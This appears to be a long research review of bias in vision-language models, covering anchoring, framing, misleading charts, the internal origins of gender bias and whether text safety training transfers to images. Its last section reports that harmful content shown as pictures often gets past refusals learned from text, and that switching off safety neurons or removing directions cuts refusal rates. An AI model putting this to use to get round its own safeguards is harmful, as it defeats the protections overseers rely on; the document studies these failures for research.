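The difference between the two Qwen models doesn't show that images triple anchoring, because the models are from different generations and did different tasks. One rated scenery, where there is no correct answer, and the other answered factual questions. The numbers they saw also differed, since one looked like an instruction and the other was about a slot machine.

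The missing comparison would use the same models, photographs and question throughout:

| Version | Photograph | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Clean | Question only |
| Anchor in the image | "Score: 2/10" or "Score: 8/10" drawn on it | Question only |
| Anchor in text | Clean | "Score: 2/10" or "Score: 8/10", then the question |
| Control in the image | "Score: X/10" drawn on it | Question only |
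| Control in text | Clean | "Score: X/10", then the question |

The main result would be the bias gap in each modality, which is the average rating with the 8 minus the average rating with the 2. If the gap were 3 points for both the typed and the drawn number, the bias would have carried over at full strength. The controls, which keep a literal X, would show how much any extra text changes the ratings. Every version includes a photograph, so the presence of an image can't explain a difference between them.

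Misrecognition would probably matter less here than with faces. Shalankin's classifiers identified the number almost perfectly in all five models, so the information reaches the language model. Asking each model what number the image shows would still be worthwhile.

### Numbers that nobody has written down

A picture can also suggest a quantity without any digits. Suppose a model sees a jar with either 10 or 60 marbles and then estimates how many shops a town has. If the fuller jar led to higher estimates, the anchor would have worked without any text. This would be a stronger test of whether anchoring extends to what a model sees, but published tests of this kind are hard to find.

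The result would also be harder to interpret, because a model that can't tell 10 marbles from 60 would show no gap even if numbers normally anchor it. A model might also represent the quantity but fail to express it in its answer. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models dotted surfaces and asked how steeply they sloped. The models mostly gave the same few answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the slope. Yet the vectors from the image part of four models were strongly related to the real geometry.

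That paper calls these repeated answers "anchors", which is a different use of the word. The answers cluster on a few favorite values, but no number in the input has pulled them there. In anchoring as psychologists use the term, changing the number changes the answer. A model that says 45° to everything has no bias gap at all. (One of the models, Moondream, did copy an example value of −23° from its prompt, which is closer to the usual meaning.)

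### Kind pictures, selfish pictures and colored tables

*The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested whether an unrelated picture changes how models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses $1, and if both defect, each loses $3. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses $5. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, but both lose more if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The prompt called the choices C and D and never mentioned cooperation.

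Six models saw 30 generated pictures of kind or helpful people and 30 of aggressive or selfish people, and made 200 choices for each picture. In a second experiment, the picture was a colored table of the payoffs. One version had mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, and the other swapped the colors. Each model made 1,000 choices per version. The table shows how often they defected:

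| Model | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures | Cooperation in green | Defection in green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 38.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 58.2% | 60.0% |

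Five of the six models defected significantly more often when shown selfish pictures. The sixth, Llama 3.2, responded to neither the pictures nor the colors. Ong describes this as robustness, but the model may have registered little of what was in the pictures.

The effects of the pictures were mostly small. Ong reports a "large" standardized effect for GPT-4o, although its defection rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The standardized effect divides the difference by how much the results vary between pictures, and they varied little because GPT-4o almost never defected with any of them.

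Adding a picture could affect a model's defection rate more than what the picture showed. Pixtral defected 37% of the time with no picture, 63% with kind pictures and 73% with selfish ones, so the difference between no picture and a kind one was about 26 points, compared with 10 between kind and selfish. But Qwen2.5-VL defected about as often with no picture (40%) as with selfish ones, so it was mainly the kind pictures that changed its rate.

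The experiment also may not show priming in the psychological sense. The prompt told the model that it was playing against another player, then included a picture of a person. A model could treat that person as its opponent and reasonably predict that someone who looks aggressive will defect. Similarly, green shading in a payoff table often marks the recommended option. Using a picture of a selfish animal, or stating that the person pictured was not the opponent, would help separate priming from predictions about the opponent.

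Asking the models to reason step by step had more effect here than in the anchoring study. The difference between selfish and kind pictures fell from about 8 percentage points to 2 in Qwen2.5-VL, and from about 9 points to less than 1 in Pixtral. However, the step-by-step prompt also told the models to plan ahead and think about the other player, and both models defected more often overall when given it. This change in strategy may partly explain the smaller difference. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the difference significantly only in GPT-4o.

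Like the anchoring study, this one didn't test written versions of its pictures, such as "a person is helping a stranger" or "a person is grabbing someone else's money." So we don't know whether the pictures had more or less influence than words would have.

### The same objects as pictures and as words

One study did give models the same information as images and as text. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested how Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude generalize from a few examples, using photographs of simple toys that varied in color and shape, and written descriptions of the same toys.

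In one task, a model learned that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. Answering "dax" meant generalizing by shape, and answering "fep" meant generalizing by color. The examples fit either answer, so the model's choice shows which feature it prefers. In another task, the model learned a single word and had to decide which other toys the word applied to. In a third, it picked the odd one out from a set in which one toy had a different color and another had a different shape.

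The models generally preferred shape, and overall this preference was significantly stronger with photographs than with words in all three models. But when picking the odd one out, GPT-4o and Claude relied on shape more with words than with photographs, although this difference was significant only for Claude.

When the object was described in words, the order of its features also mattered. The models were more likely to generalize by shape after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than when the phrase put color first. Allen and colleagues suggest that a model may infer that the first feature is more important, because people tend to mention what is relevant. A photograph shows color and shape together, so a model can't infer importance from their order.

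Word order may account for some of the difference between photographs and words. The main comparison used ordinary phrases such as "a red cube", which put the color first and may have pushed the models toward color, making their preference for shape look weaker in text. Comparing the photographs with an average over both word orders would be fairer.

The study shows a problem that affects both anchoring and framing, though it isn't about either. A sentence has to mention some things first and can leave others out, while a picture usually shows them all at once.

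### Gains and losses in a picture

Framing depends on this kind of selection. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who will die, while a picture of 600 figures with 200 in green shows both groups, even if it draws attention to the survivors. A visual version of the disease problem could highlight the 200 survivors in one picture and the 400 deaths in the other. The prompt would have to describe the options neutrally, because otherwise its wording could cause the effect.

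No published study appears to test this with images and also give the same models the written version. Such a study would not be difficult to run, because Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the models in the study of written advice, also accepts images. Gain and loss wording changed its recommendation in 21.6% of cases, so there is already a text result to compare with.

Several studies with "framing" in the title vary the question, so they don't test whether framing works through images. *Tinted Frames*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, keeps the picture the same and changes the question from open-ended to yes-or-no or multiple-choice. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests questions that suggest an answer. Nine text models were right 70% to 90% of the time when a multiple-choice question suggested the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one.

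The wording of a question can also change how much stereotyping a test finds. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) found that bias scores on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, were on average twice as high for negative questions as for non-negative ones. An image test that changes the question's wording as well as the cue could therefore find a difference that the image did not cause.

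### Misleading charts

The closest visual counterpart to framing is a chart that presents accurate data in a misleading way. Suppose one football club earns 580 million dollars and another earns 670 million, about 16% more. If the vertical axis starts at zero, the second bar is about 16% taller. If the axis starts at 550 million, the bars show only the 30 and 120 million above that point, so the second is four times as tall even though the axis is labeled correctly.

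In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a misleading feature such as a truncated or upside-down axis. Ten models answered the same question about both, for example how large the difference between two bars is, on a seven-point scale. The data determine the correct answer. The score is the average increase in error:

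score = average of (error with misleading chart − error with faithful chart)

If the correct answer is 3 and a model answers 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so that pair contributes 2. These are the scores for two kinds of misleading axis:

| Model | Truncated axis | Upside-down axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.39 |
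| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.09 | 1.99 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.53 | 2.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.00 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.15 | 2.11 |

Truncated axes misled several models but had almost no effect on the two Gemini models. A model can score near zero without reading the chart properly. Qwen3-VL-2B apparently gave the same answer to both charts in every truncated-axis pair, which could also happen if it ignored the bars. Gemma 3's answers changed significantly but didn't become less accurate overall.

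These errors also differ from framing effects because the chart questions have correct answers, so a model that gets them wrong has misread the data. In the disease problem, a model can understand both descriptions and still choose differently depending on which one it is given. A closer match to framing would be to check that a model can read the values in the truncated chart, then ask it for a decision, such as which club to invest in.

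An earlier study, *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to comparing images with text. It tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, which on average answered 26.4% of questions about misleading charts correctly, about the same as guessing. When three of the models turned each chart into a written table and a text-only model answered from the table alone, accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points.

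This suggests that the visual presentation caused many of the errors, but it isn't a test of carry-over, because a different model answered the questions and the table removed the misleading axis instead of putting it into words. A written equivalent would keep the distortion, for example by stating that one club earned 30 million dollars above a baseline of 550 million and the other 120 million above it. If the same model exaggerated the difference both after reading that sentence and after seeing the truncated chart, the effect would have carried over.

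## Where inside a model do text and image biases come apart?

A bias can differ between text and images because of what the encoder learned, what the backbone learned, or how the two are joined. Experiments that alter a model's internal vectors show that gender information in an image affects the model's answers, and that knowledge stored in the backbone can override what the image shows. But no published study appears to have separated all three sources for the same stereotype, and some researchers attribute bias to the encoder on evidence that fits the other two sources equally well.

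### Three possible sources

Suppose the employer's model picks "emotional" more often for women than for men, and the gap is larger with photographs than with text.

The image encoder could cause the difference. Image encoders often learn from captioned photographs, and if captions for photographs of women mention feelings more often, the vectors for women's faces may already resemble those for emotional scenes. A written prompt never passes through the image encoder, so a text-only test can't detect this bias.

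The association could instead be in the backbone. A photograph would then trigger the stereotype once the model registers that it shows a woman.

The third possibility is that the difference arises in the connecting layer or the joint training on images and text. Even if the encoder represents gender clearly and the backbone holds the stereotype, the image vectors may trigger that stereotype more or less strongly than the word "woman" does.

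| Source | What a paired text and image test would find | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | A gap with photographs that need not appear in text | Replacing the encoder changes only the image gap |
| Backbone | Gaps in the same direction and on the same items, after allowing for misrecognition | Removing the association from the backbone shrinks both gaps |
| Joining | Gaps of different sizes, even if the model recognizes gender equally well in both | Retraining only the connecting layer changes only the image gap |

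The encoder and the joining predict similar results, so a paired test can't tell them apart. Replacing the encoder doesn't fully solve this, because a new encoder needs a new connecting layer. (Ambilduke and colleagues' division into acoustic, backbone and interaction effects has a similar limit, since it too relies on comparing answers.)

Researchers therefore look inside the model to measure whether its vectors contain a gender signal and whether that signal correlates with its answers. A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the signal. To get causal evidence of that, researchers change the vectors and see whether the answers change.

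### Pictures that hide a person's gender

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compared models' answers with their internal signals. They used an image generator to make over 800 pictures of workers with missing or hidden faces, across 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. They showed the remaining pictures to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

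When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually calling the person male. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often each model answered "male" for seven of the occupations:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
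|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models usually answered "male", even for most occupations where women are a large majority. In one example, Qwen2-VL's reasoning described flower shops as typically associated with women, but its answer was still "male".

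Neither a male default nor occupational stereotypes can explain all of these answers. All four models answered "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers. The pictures may have contained subtle cues, such as build or posture, that the annotator didn't notice.

### How LALS measures a gender signal

To measure what the models represent internally, Marin-Llobet and colleagues introduced the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). It builds on *LatentLens* (2026), a method that takes an image vector from inside the backbone and finds the texts with the most similar vectors. For an image patch showing a church tower, the closest matches included "large tower with clocks".

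LALS uses a fixed list of gendered words instead, with equal numbers of female terms ("woman", "mother") and male terms ("man", "father"). At each layer of the backbone, it projects every image vector into the space of the text vectors and finds the 20 nearest words. The score for that vector is:

LALS = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20

If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.40. A score of +1 means all 20 are female, and −1 means all 20 are male. The image's overall score is the average over the 5% of its vectors with scores furthest from zero.

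The method passed several checks. Scores were close to zero for scenes without people. When the researchers added a man or a woman to a kitchen scene, a signal matching that person's gender appeared at their position in the image. Shuffling the gender labels on the word list removed 98% of the signal. Scores from a separate classifier, trained on images of people whose gender was visible, correlated moderately (0.52) with LALS scores on the ambiguous pictures.

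### Different patterns for images and text

The image vectors for occupations such as firefighter and construction worker leaned male from the first layers to the last. The vectors for nurses and makeup artists leaned female, most strongly about 70% to 80% of the way through the backbone and less so by the end.

A third group of occupations, including florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal collapsed near the final layers and in some cases became male. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues pooled the four models' guesses, most were "male" for each of these occupations. No occupation showed the opposite, a male signal in the middle layers and mostly "female" guesses.

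Qwen2-VL was then given only the names of occupations, with no picture, and LALS was calculated for the text vectors. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female signal grew in the late layers instead of fading.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female signals before the model answers. But the model produces its answer from the vector at the end of the prompt, which collects information from the image vectors in earlier layers. The female signal could therefore fade from the image vectors after the model has used it. The fading correlates with "male" answers across occupations, but that doesn't show that it causes them.

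### Alignment training and clothing color

The first of two further tests for the source of these signals compared the ordinary Qwen2-VL with its base version, which has had no instruction tuning. The base version had the same patterns, though its female signal collapsed less. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen the pattern but not create it.

This comparison is less useful for telling whether the pattern came from the encoder, the backbone or the joining of the two, because the base version is already a vision-language model, with both parts joined and trained on images.

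The second test changed only the color of one item of clothing in each picture. Giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved the male signal, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue scrubs. This is causal evidence that color affects the internal signal, but it doesn't show where the model associates pink with women. The encoder might only detect the color, and the backbone might make the association.

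### Removing and adding the signal

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also changed the image vectors directly. In the first intervention, they subtracted the average vector for male words from the average for female words and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "gender direction", d. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they replaced each image vector h with:

h − (h · d) d

The product h · d measures how far h points in the gender direction, and the formula removes that part and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Among 20 pictures per occupation, the number of "female" answers fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers and from 10 to 8 for librarians, and stayed at zero for firefighters.

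The second intervention added a female direction, calculated from pictures of people whose gender was visible, to the image vectors for three occupations that usually got "male" answers. In the middle layers of Qwen2-VL, this raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, the share reached about 97%. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbing the model in general doesn't explain the change.

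Together, the two interventions are causal evidence that gender information in the middle layers affects the answer. The first removed a signal that was already there, but it had no random control and used few pictures. The second added a signal taken from visibly female people, which is much like showing the model a woman, so it is less informative about ambiguous pictures.

Qwen2-VL may answer "male" by default when the image vectors contain little information about gender. Removing the gender signal in this direction led to more "male" answers for nurses. For firefighters, it produced no "female" answers, although it should have produced some if the "male" answers depended on a male signal in this direction. These results would fit a default held in the backbone, but one direction at one layer isn't enough to establish this, since other parts of the vectors may also contain gender information.

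### Does the bias originate in the vision encoder?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the gender associations "originate in the vision encoder rather than the language backbone". Their main evidence is that the signal fades for images but grows for text. This shows that the backbone's layers contain different signals for a picture of a nurse and for the word "nurse", but it doesn't show that the encoder caused the difference.

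Every LALS score comes from inside the backbone, after the image has passed through both the encoder and the connecting layer. By the middle layers, the backbone has also altered the image vectors many times. The late collapse happens in the backbone, so the encoder can't be its only cause. The backbone may process image vectors differently from word vectors, or the connecting layer may have placed the image vectors where the association with women is weaker.

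The word "nurse" is also an explicit cue, while the picture is an implicit one, so a fairer comparison would describe the same scene in words. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses this kind of design to compare how models process images and text. In each of its five tasks, a picture and a written description contain the same information. The design is useful here even if none of the tasks involves stereotypes.

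The researchers acknowledge other limits. They haven't tested how much LALS depends on the LatentLens projection, which may be less reliable in early layers. Their word list treats gender as binary and contains only English words. They tested removing the gender direction in one model and adding it in two. Adding it in late layers had no effect, but vectors there are several times larger, so the same addition was a proportionally smaller change. They also say the components that cause the late collapse remain unknown.

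*VIGNETTE* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about encoders from even less direct evidence. Llama 3.2 selected people with British and other European identities more often with images than with text alone, and people with Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani identities less often. The paper attributes the difference to the vision component, but it could come from any of the three sources.

### Changing one part at a time

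*Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried to locate bias by changing one part of GLIP, an older object detector that takes an image and a list of possible objects. GLIP tended to wrongly report pets and furniture in pictures of women, and vehicles in pictures of men. Hiding the people in the images reduced this bias by about 33% on one dataset, while replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by about 15%. This is causal evidence, but the two changes aren't equivalent, because hiding a person removes their clothing and pose as well as their gender.

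In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) trained either the image part or the text part of a model on faces with counter-stereotypical features and froze the other part. They then measured the gap between how accurately the model identified the gender of men and of women in pictures of two people. In CLIP, which matches images with text, training the image part reduced this gap from 0.30 to 0.08, while training the text part reduced it to 0.17. In PaliGemma2, which generates text, training the text part reduced the gap more, from 0.45 to 0.07, compared with 0.18 for the image part.

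Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image part is more biased in CLIP and the text part in PaliGemma2. But training one part, especially a large one, can compensate for a bias that comes from another, and PaliGemma2's text part has about five times as many parameters as its image part. Training the image part also reduced the model's average accuracy from 0.68 to 0.56, so the smaller difference partly reflects worse answers about women.

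### Encoder bias and image search

The clearest evidence that encoders contain social associations comes from systems with no backbone between the encoder and the result. CLIP, one such system, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. It can find captions for a photograph by ranking them by how similar their vectors are to the photograph's. Some vision-language models, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder.

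Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested whether bias in these vectors predicts bias in search results. They used two versions of CLIP and a third model, BLIP-2. For each photograph of a face, they compared its vector with those of 25 very positive and 25 very negative words:

internal bias = (average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words) / standard deviation of all the similarities

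They then had the model find the 500 closest matches for the photograph among about 20,000 sentences such as "This is the word happy", and averaged how positive the words were. If the photographs with the most negative internal scores also match the most negative words, the two measures are strongly correlated.

In this test, the average rank correlation was 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, which covered six groups defined by race and gender and searches in both directions, it was 0.83. Some of these analyses were baselines that didn't measure social bias, such as whether pleasant images retrieve positive words, but the average correlations in the four main experiments were still between 0.78 and 0.91. On average, the internal associations were most negative for Black women and most positive for Asian women.

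Ghate and colleagues say that these results don't fully establish causality. The design also partly accounts for the high correlation, because both measures depend on the similarity between the same image and text vectors. The result helps predict which photographs will produce biased searches, but it isn't independent evidence that one bias causes the other.

In a model that generates text, the link may be weaker, because the connecting layer and the backbone can both change how an association in the encoder affects the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ran a small search test with image vectors from a vision-language model. Between 70% and 80% of the closest matches for ambiguous florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women, even though the models' answers usually leaned male. They call the result preliminary because the matches may reflect the setting, since the women in their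 reference pictures were indoors and the men outdoors.

### When stored knowledge overrides a picture

A model can also give a biased answer about a picture even if its encoder has no gender associations. It may recognize a nurse, and the backbone may add the expectation that nurses are women. Research on objects suggests that such expectations can be strong.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to change the number of a feature, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. They asked 16 vision-language models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5, to count that feature. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on edited ones. In 77% of the errors on edited pictures, the model gave the usual number. People counted correctly in 97.5% of the edited pictures.

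Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge must come from the visual side, but a model could recognize a rabbit in the picture and then use what its backbone learned about rabbits from text. The test shows that a picture is enough to trigger the expectation, but not where the model stores it.

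The models also seem to have some of the visual information they need. Increasing 14 open models' attention to the altered feature raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), hiding the image vectors that suggest the familiar answer improved accuracy more than hiding random ones on all five tasks and in both models. Both results are causal because the researchers changed how the models used the image and the answers improved.

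Models sometimes answer from the image even when the question calls for stored knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. The models were right only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often gave the color in the picture.

Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the components that allow a model to answer "red". They identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence. Most of these heads were in the second half of the backbone. They switched the heads off for pictures on which the model had originally answered both kinds of question correctly. When the question asked for the usual color, 68% to 96% of the answers changed to the visible color. When it asked for the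 color in the picture, only 0.8% to 7.5% changed.

This is strong causal evidence that particular parts of the backbone bring stored knowledge into an answer about an image. The color results may differ from the counting results because a strawberry's color is easy to see, while counting ears requires the model to examine a detail. If so, stereotypes should matter most when a picture leaves the answer open, as when a worker's face is hidden. Lietzow and colleagues tested only colors, so it is unclear whether the same heads supply gender stereotypes.

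Evidence that models detect the right answer in an image but don't use it is often weaker. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues had five models fill in a missing word in a picture's caption. Even when a model had correctly answered questions about the relevant parts of the picture, its accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower if the caption alone strongly suggested a wrong word. This is a correlation, and those captions may have been harder in other ways. The researchers also found cases in which rewording the caption changed the answer, but they selected these cases and say they don't show how common the effect is.

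*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that three models were 15 to 22 points more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in eight attempts than in a single attempt. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had perceived the evidence, though extra attempts would also help a model that was guessing.

### How the joining can add bias

Some of the influence of language may enter at the step that joins images to text. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that training pushes image vectors too close to text vectors, so that general patterns from captions obscure details of the picture. For example, a model may report a cup on an empty dining table because cups and dining tables often appear together in captions.

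To test this, they found the main directions in which caption vectors vary and removed those directions from the image vectors. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the same operation for gender, but here it removes several directions. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5.

The intervention shows that these directions contribute to false descriptions, but not that the joining introduced them, since the encoder's vectors could already have contained them. Saini and colleagues also didn't measure social bias. Repeating the "logical" or "emotional" test with and without these directions would show whether they affect stereotypes. If removing them narrowed the gap with photographs while the model still recognized gender equally well, the bias would depend on language patterns in the image vectors,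 not just on the gender the model recognizes.

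## Does alignment training on text change how models respond to images and speech?

Alignment training on text can change how a model responds to pictures, but it prevents harmful answers less reliably with pictures than with text. Much of the evidence comes from tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a different behavior from stereotyping. Some evidence on stereotypes comes from image search, where changing only the text side of a system often made the results more balanced.

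### Two separate questions

One question is whether a model aligned on text behaves worse with images. Another is whether additional text-only training improves its behavior with images. The answer to both can be yes. Suppose an invented model refuses harmful requests this often:

| | Harm described in text | Same harm shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before additional text-only training | 80% | 10% |
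| After additional text-only training | 95% | 50% |

Text-only training raised the model's refusals with pictures from 10% to 50%, although the model refused less often with pictures than without them both before and after the training. A researcher who had only the first row might wrongly conclude that text training doesn't help with images.

### Refusals that failed with pictures

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how large the difference between text and pictures can be. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, gore and pornography, and used a model to write a caption for each. They then gave three open vision-language models either the picture or the caption and asked for a description of its harmful content. The table shows how often the models avoided giving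 a harmful description of guns:

| Model | Backbone alone, caption | Full model, caption | Full model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |

Learning to process images barely changed how the models treated captions, but the refusals they had learned from text almost never occurred with pictures. No model scored above 6% with pictures in any category.

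Some of these low scores are not a safety problem, because describing a picture of a cigarette is usually harmless. The difference between captions and pictures is more informative, though it may not come entirely from modality, because a caption can name the gun outright, while a model has to recognize it in a picture.

Xu and colleagues looked for where refusals begin by converting the vectors at each layer of the backbone into predictions of the next word. They took the start to be the first layer at which a word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. Hiding a caption's harmful words from the model at these layers reduced refusals more than hiding them elsewhere. At the same layers, the vectors for a picture were not very similar to those for its caption.

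Xu and colleagues concluded that the layers responsible for refusals don't detect harmful content in pictures because the image vectors differ too much from the text vectors. In one test, adding the average vector of a picture's caption to the picture's vectors increased refusals, but this partly amounts to giving the model the caption.

A better test was to train a model whose image vectors were closer to its text vectors. For each training picture, the researchers used a caption and a related text retrieved from a database. Let I, C and R be the average vectors of the picture, the caption and the retrieved text at one layer, and let cos measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. As well as learning to answer questions about the pictures, the model learned to minimize this quantity, summed over all layers:

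−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp[cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)])

The first term rewards the model for making the picture's vector similar to the caption's. The second is larger when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the picture is.

Averaged over the seven categories, the new model avoided harmful descriptions of pictures 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% for LLaVA-1.6, which has a backbone from the same family. The backbone alone avoided harmful descriptions 34% of the time when given captions, so better matching closed much of the gap but not all.

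The new model also received a retrieved text with each test picture, and the database these texts came from included 5,000 harmful ones. Some of its refusals may therefore have been responses to text. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because even without the retrieved texts the model did better than LLaVA-1.5.

### Safety neurons for text and images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten newer models for the neurons that cause refusals. A neuron here is a single number in a model's internal calculations. The search had three steps:

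- Compare the neurons' values on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. This narrowed about a million neurons to about 2,000 candidates per model.
- Replace a candidate's value with its average for harmless requests, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to start a refusal. A candidate counted as a safety neuron if this effect was clearly larger than the typical effect of 300 control neurons.
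- Switch off the safety neurons and repeat the search, because other neurons can take over their role.

The researchers searched for safety neurons once with written requests and once with pictures. Every picture, harmful or harmless, came with the same neutral question, so only the picture could indicate harm. They found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model with text, but only 0 to 9 with pictures.

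They then switched off the neurons found with text and tested the models on a different set of harmful pictures, again with the neutral question. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Neurons found with text | Neurons found with pictures | Harmful pictures refused | Refused with text neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 89% | 75% |
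| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 93% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 55% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 89% | 63% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10% | 11% |

Across all ten models, switching off the text neurons reduced refusals of harmful pictures by an average of about 20 percentage points and refusals of harmful written requests by 43 points. Switching off the neurons found with pictures had no consistent effect on either.

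Neurons found using only text also help most of the models refuse pictures, so the mechanism is partly shared. This gives reason to expect that text training can affect responses to images. These models also refused pictures much more often than the older models Xu and colleagues tested, although the tasks were different.

The text neurons are only part of the refusal mechanism, even for text. When Li and colleagues switched them off in Qwen3.5-9B, refusals of harmful written requests fell only from 98% to 90%, while refusals of harmful pictures fell from 93% to 61%. The name "text neurons" therefore reflects how the researchers found them more than what they do.

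A model may still be able to recognize harmful pictures when a search using pictures finds no neurons responsible. Gemma-4-31B refused 89% of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the ability is spread over many neurons, each with too small an effect for the search to detect.

Removing whole directions from the models' vectors gives further evidence that the ability is spread over many directions, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears, at least in Qwen2.5-VL. In that model, removing five directions linked to harmful pictures reduced refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 reduced them by 53. With text, removing more than five made little difference. But removing five or 50 random directions also reduced refusals of pictures, by 11 and 25 points. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the reduction is already 25 points for one direction, compared with 22 for five and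 28 for 50.

When the neutral question came with harmful text rendered as an image, the models refused 88% of the time on average, compared with 65% for ordinary harmful pictures, and the rate was higher with rendered text in all ten models. Rendered text also goes through the image encoder, so information that arrives this way can trigger refusals. Part of the difference between text and pictures probably comes from whether the input states the harm explicitly.

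### Training on text and testing with pictures

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether text training helps with images by training two LLaVA models on text alone and testing them with pictures. They trained only the backbone, because all inputs eventually reach the backbone, and left the image encoder and the connecting layer unchanged.

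Their method, called unlearning, trains a model to stop producing certain answers. It minimizes a combination of three quantities:

−0.5 × L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is high when the model is unlikely to give a harmful answer, so the minus sign trains the model to avoid such answers. L_refuse is low when the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. L_keep measures how far the trained model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from those of the original model.

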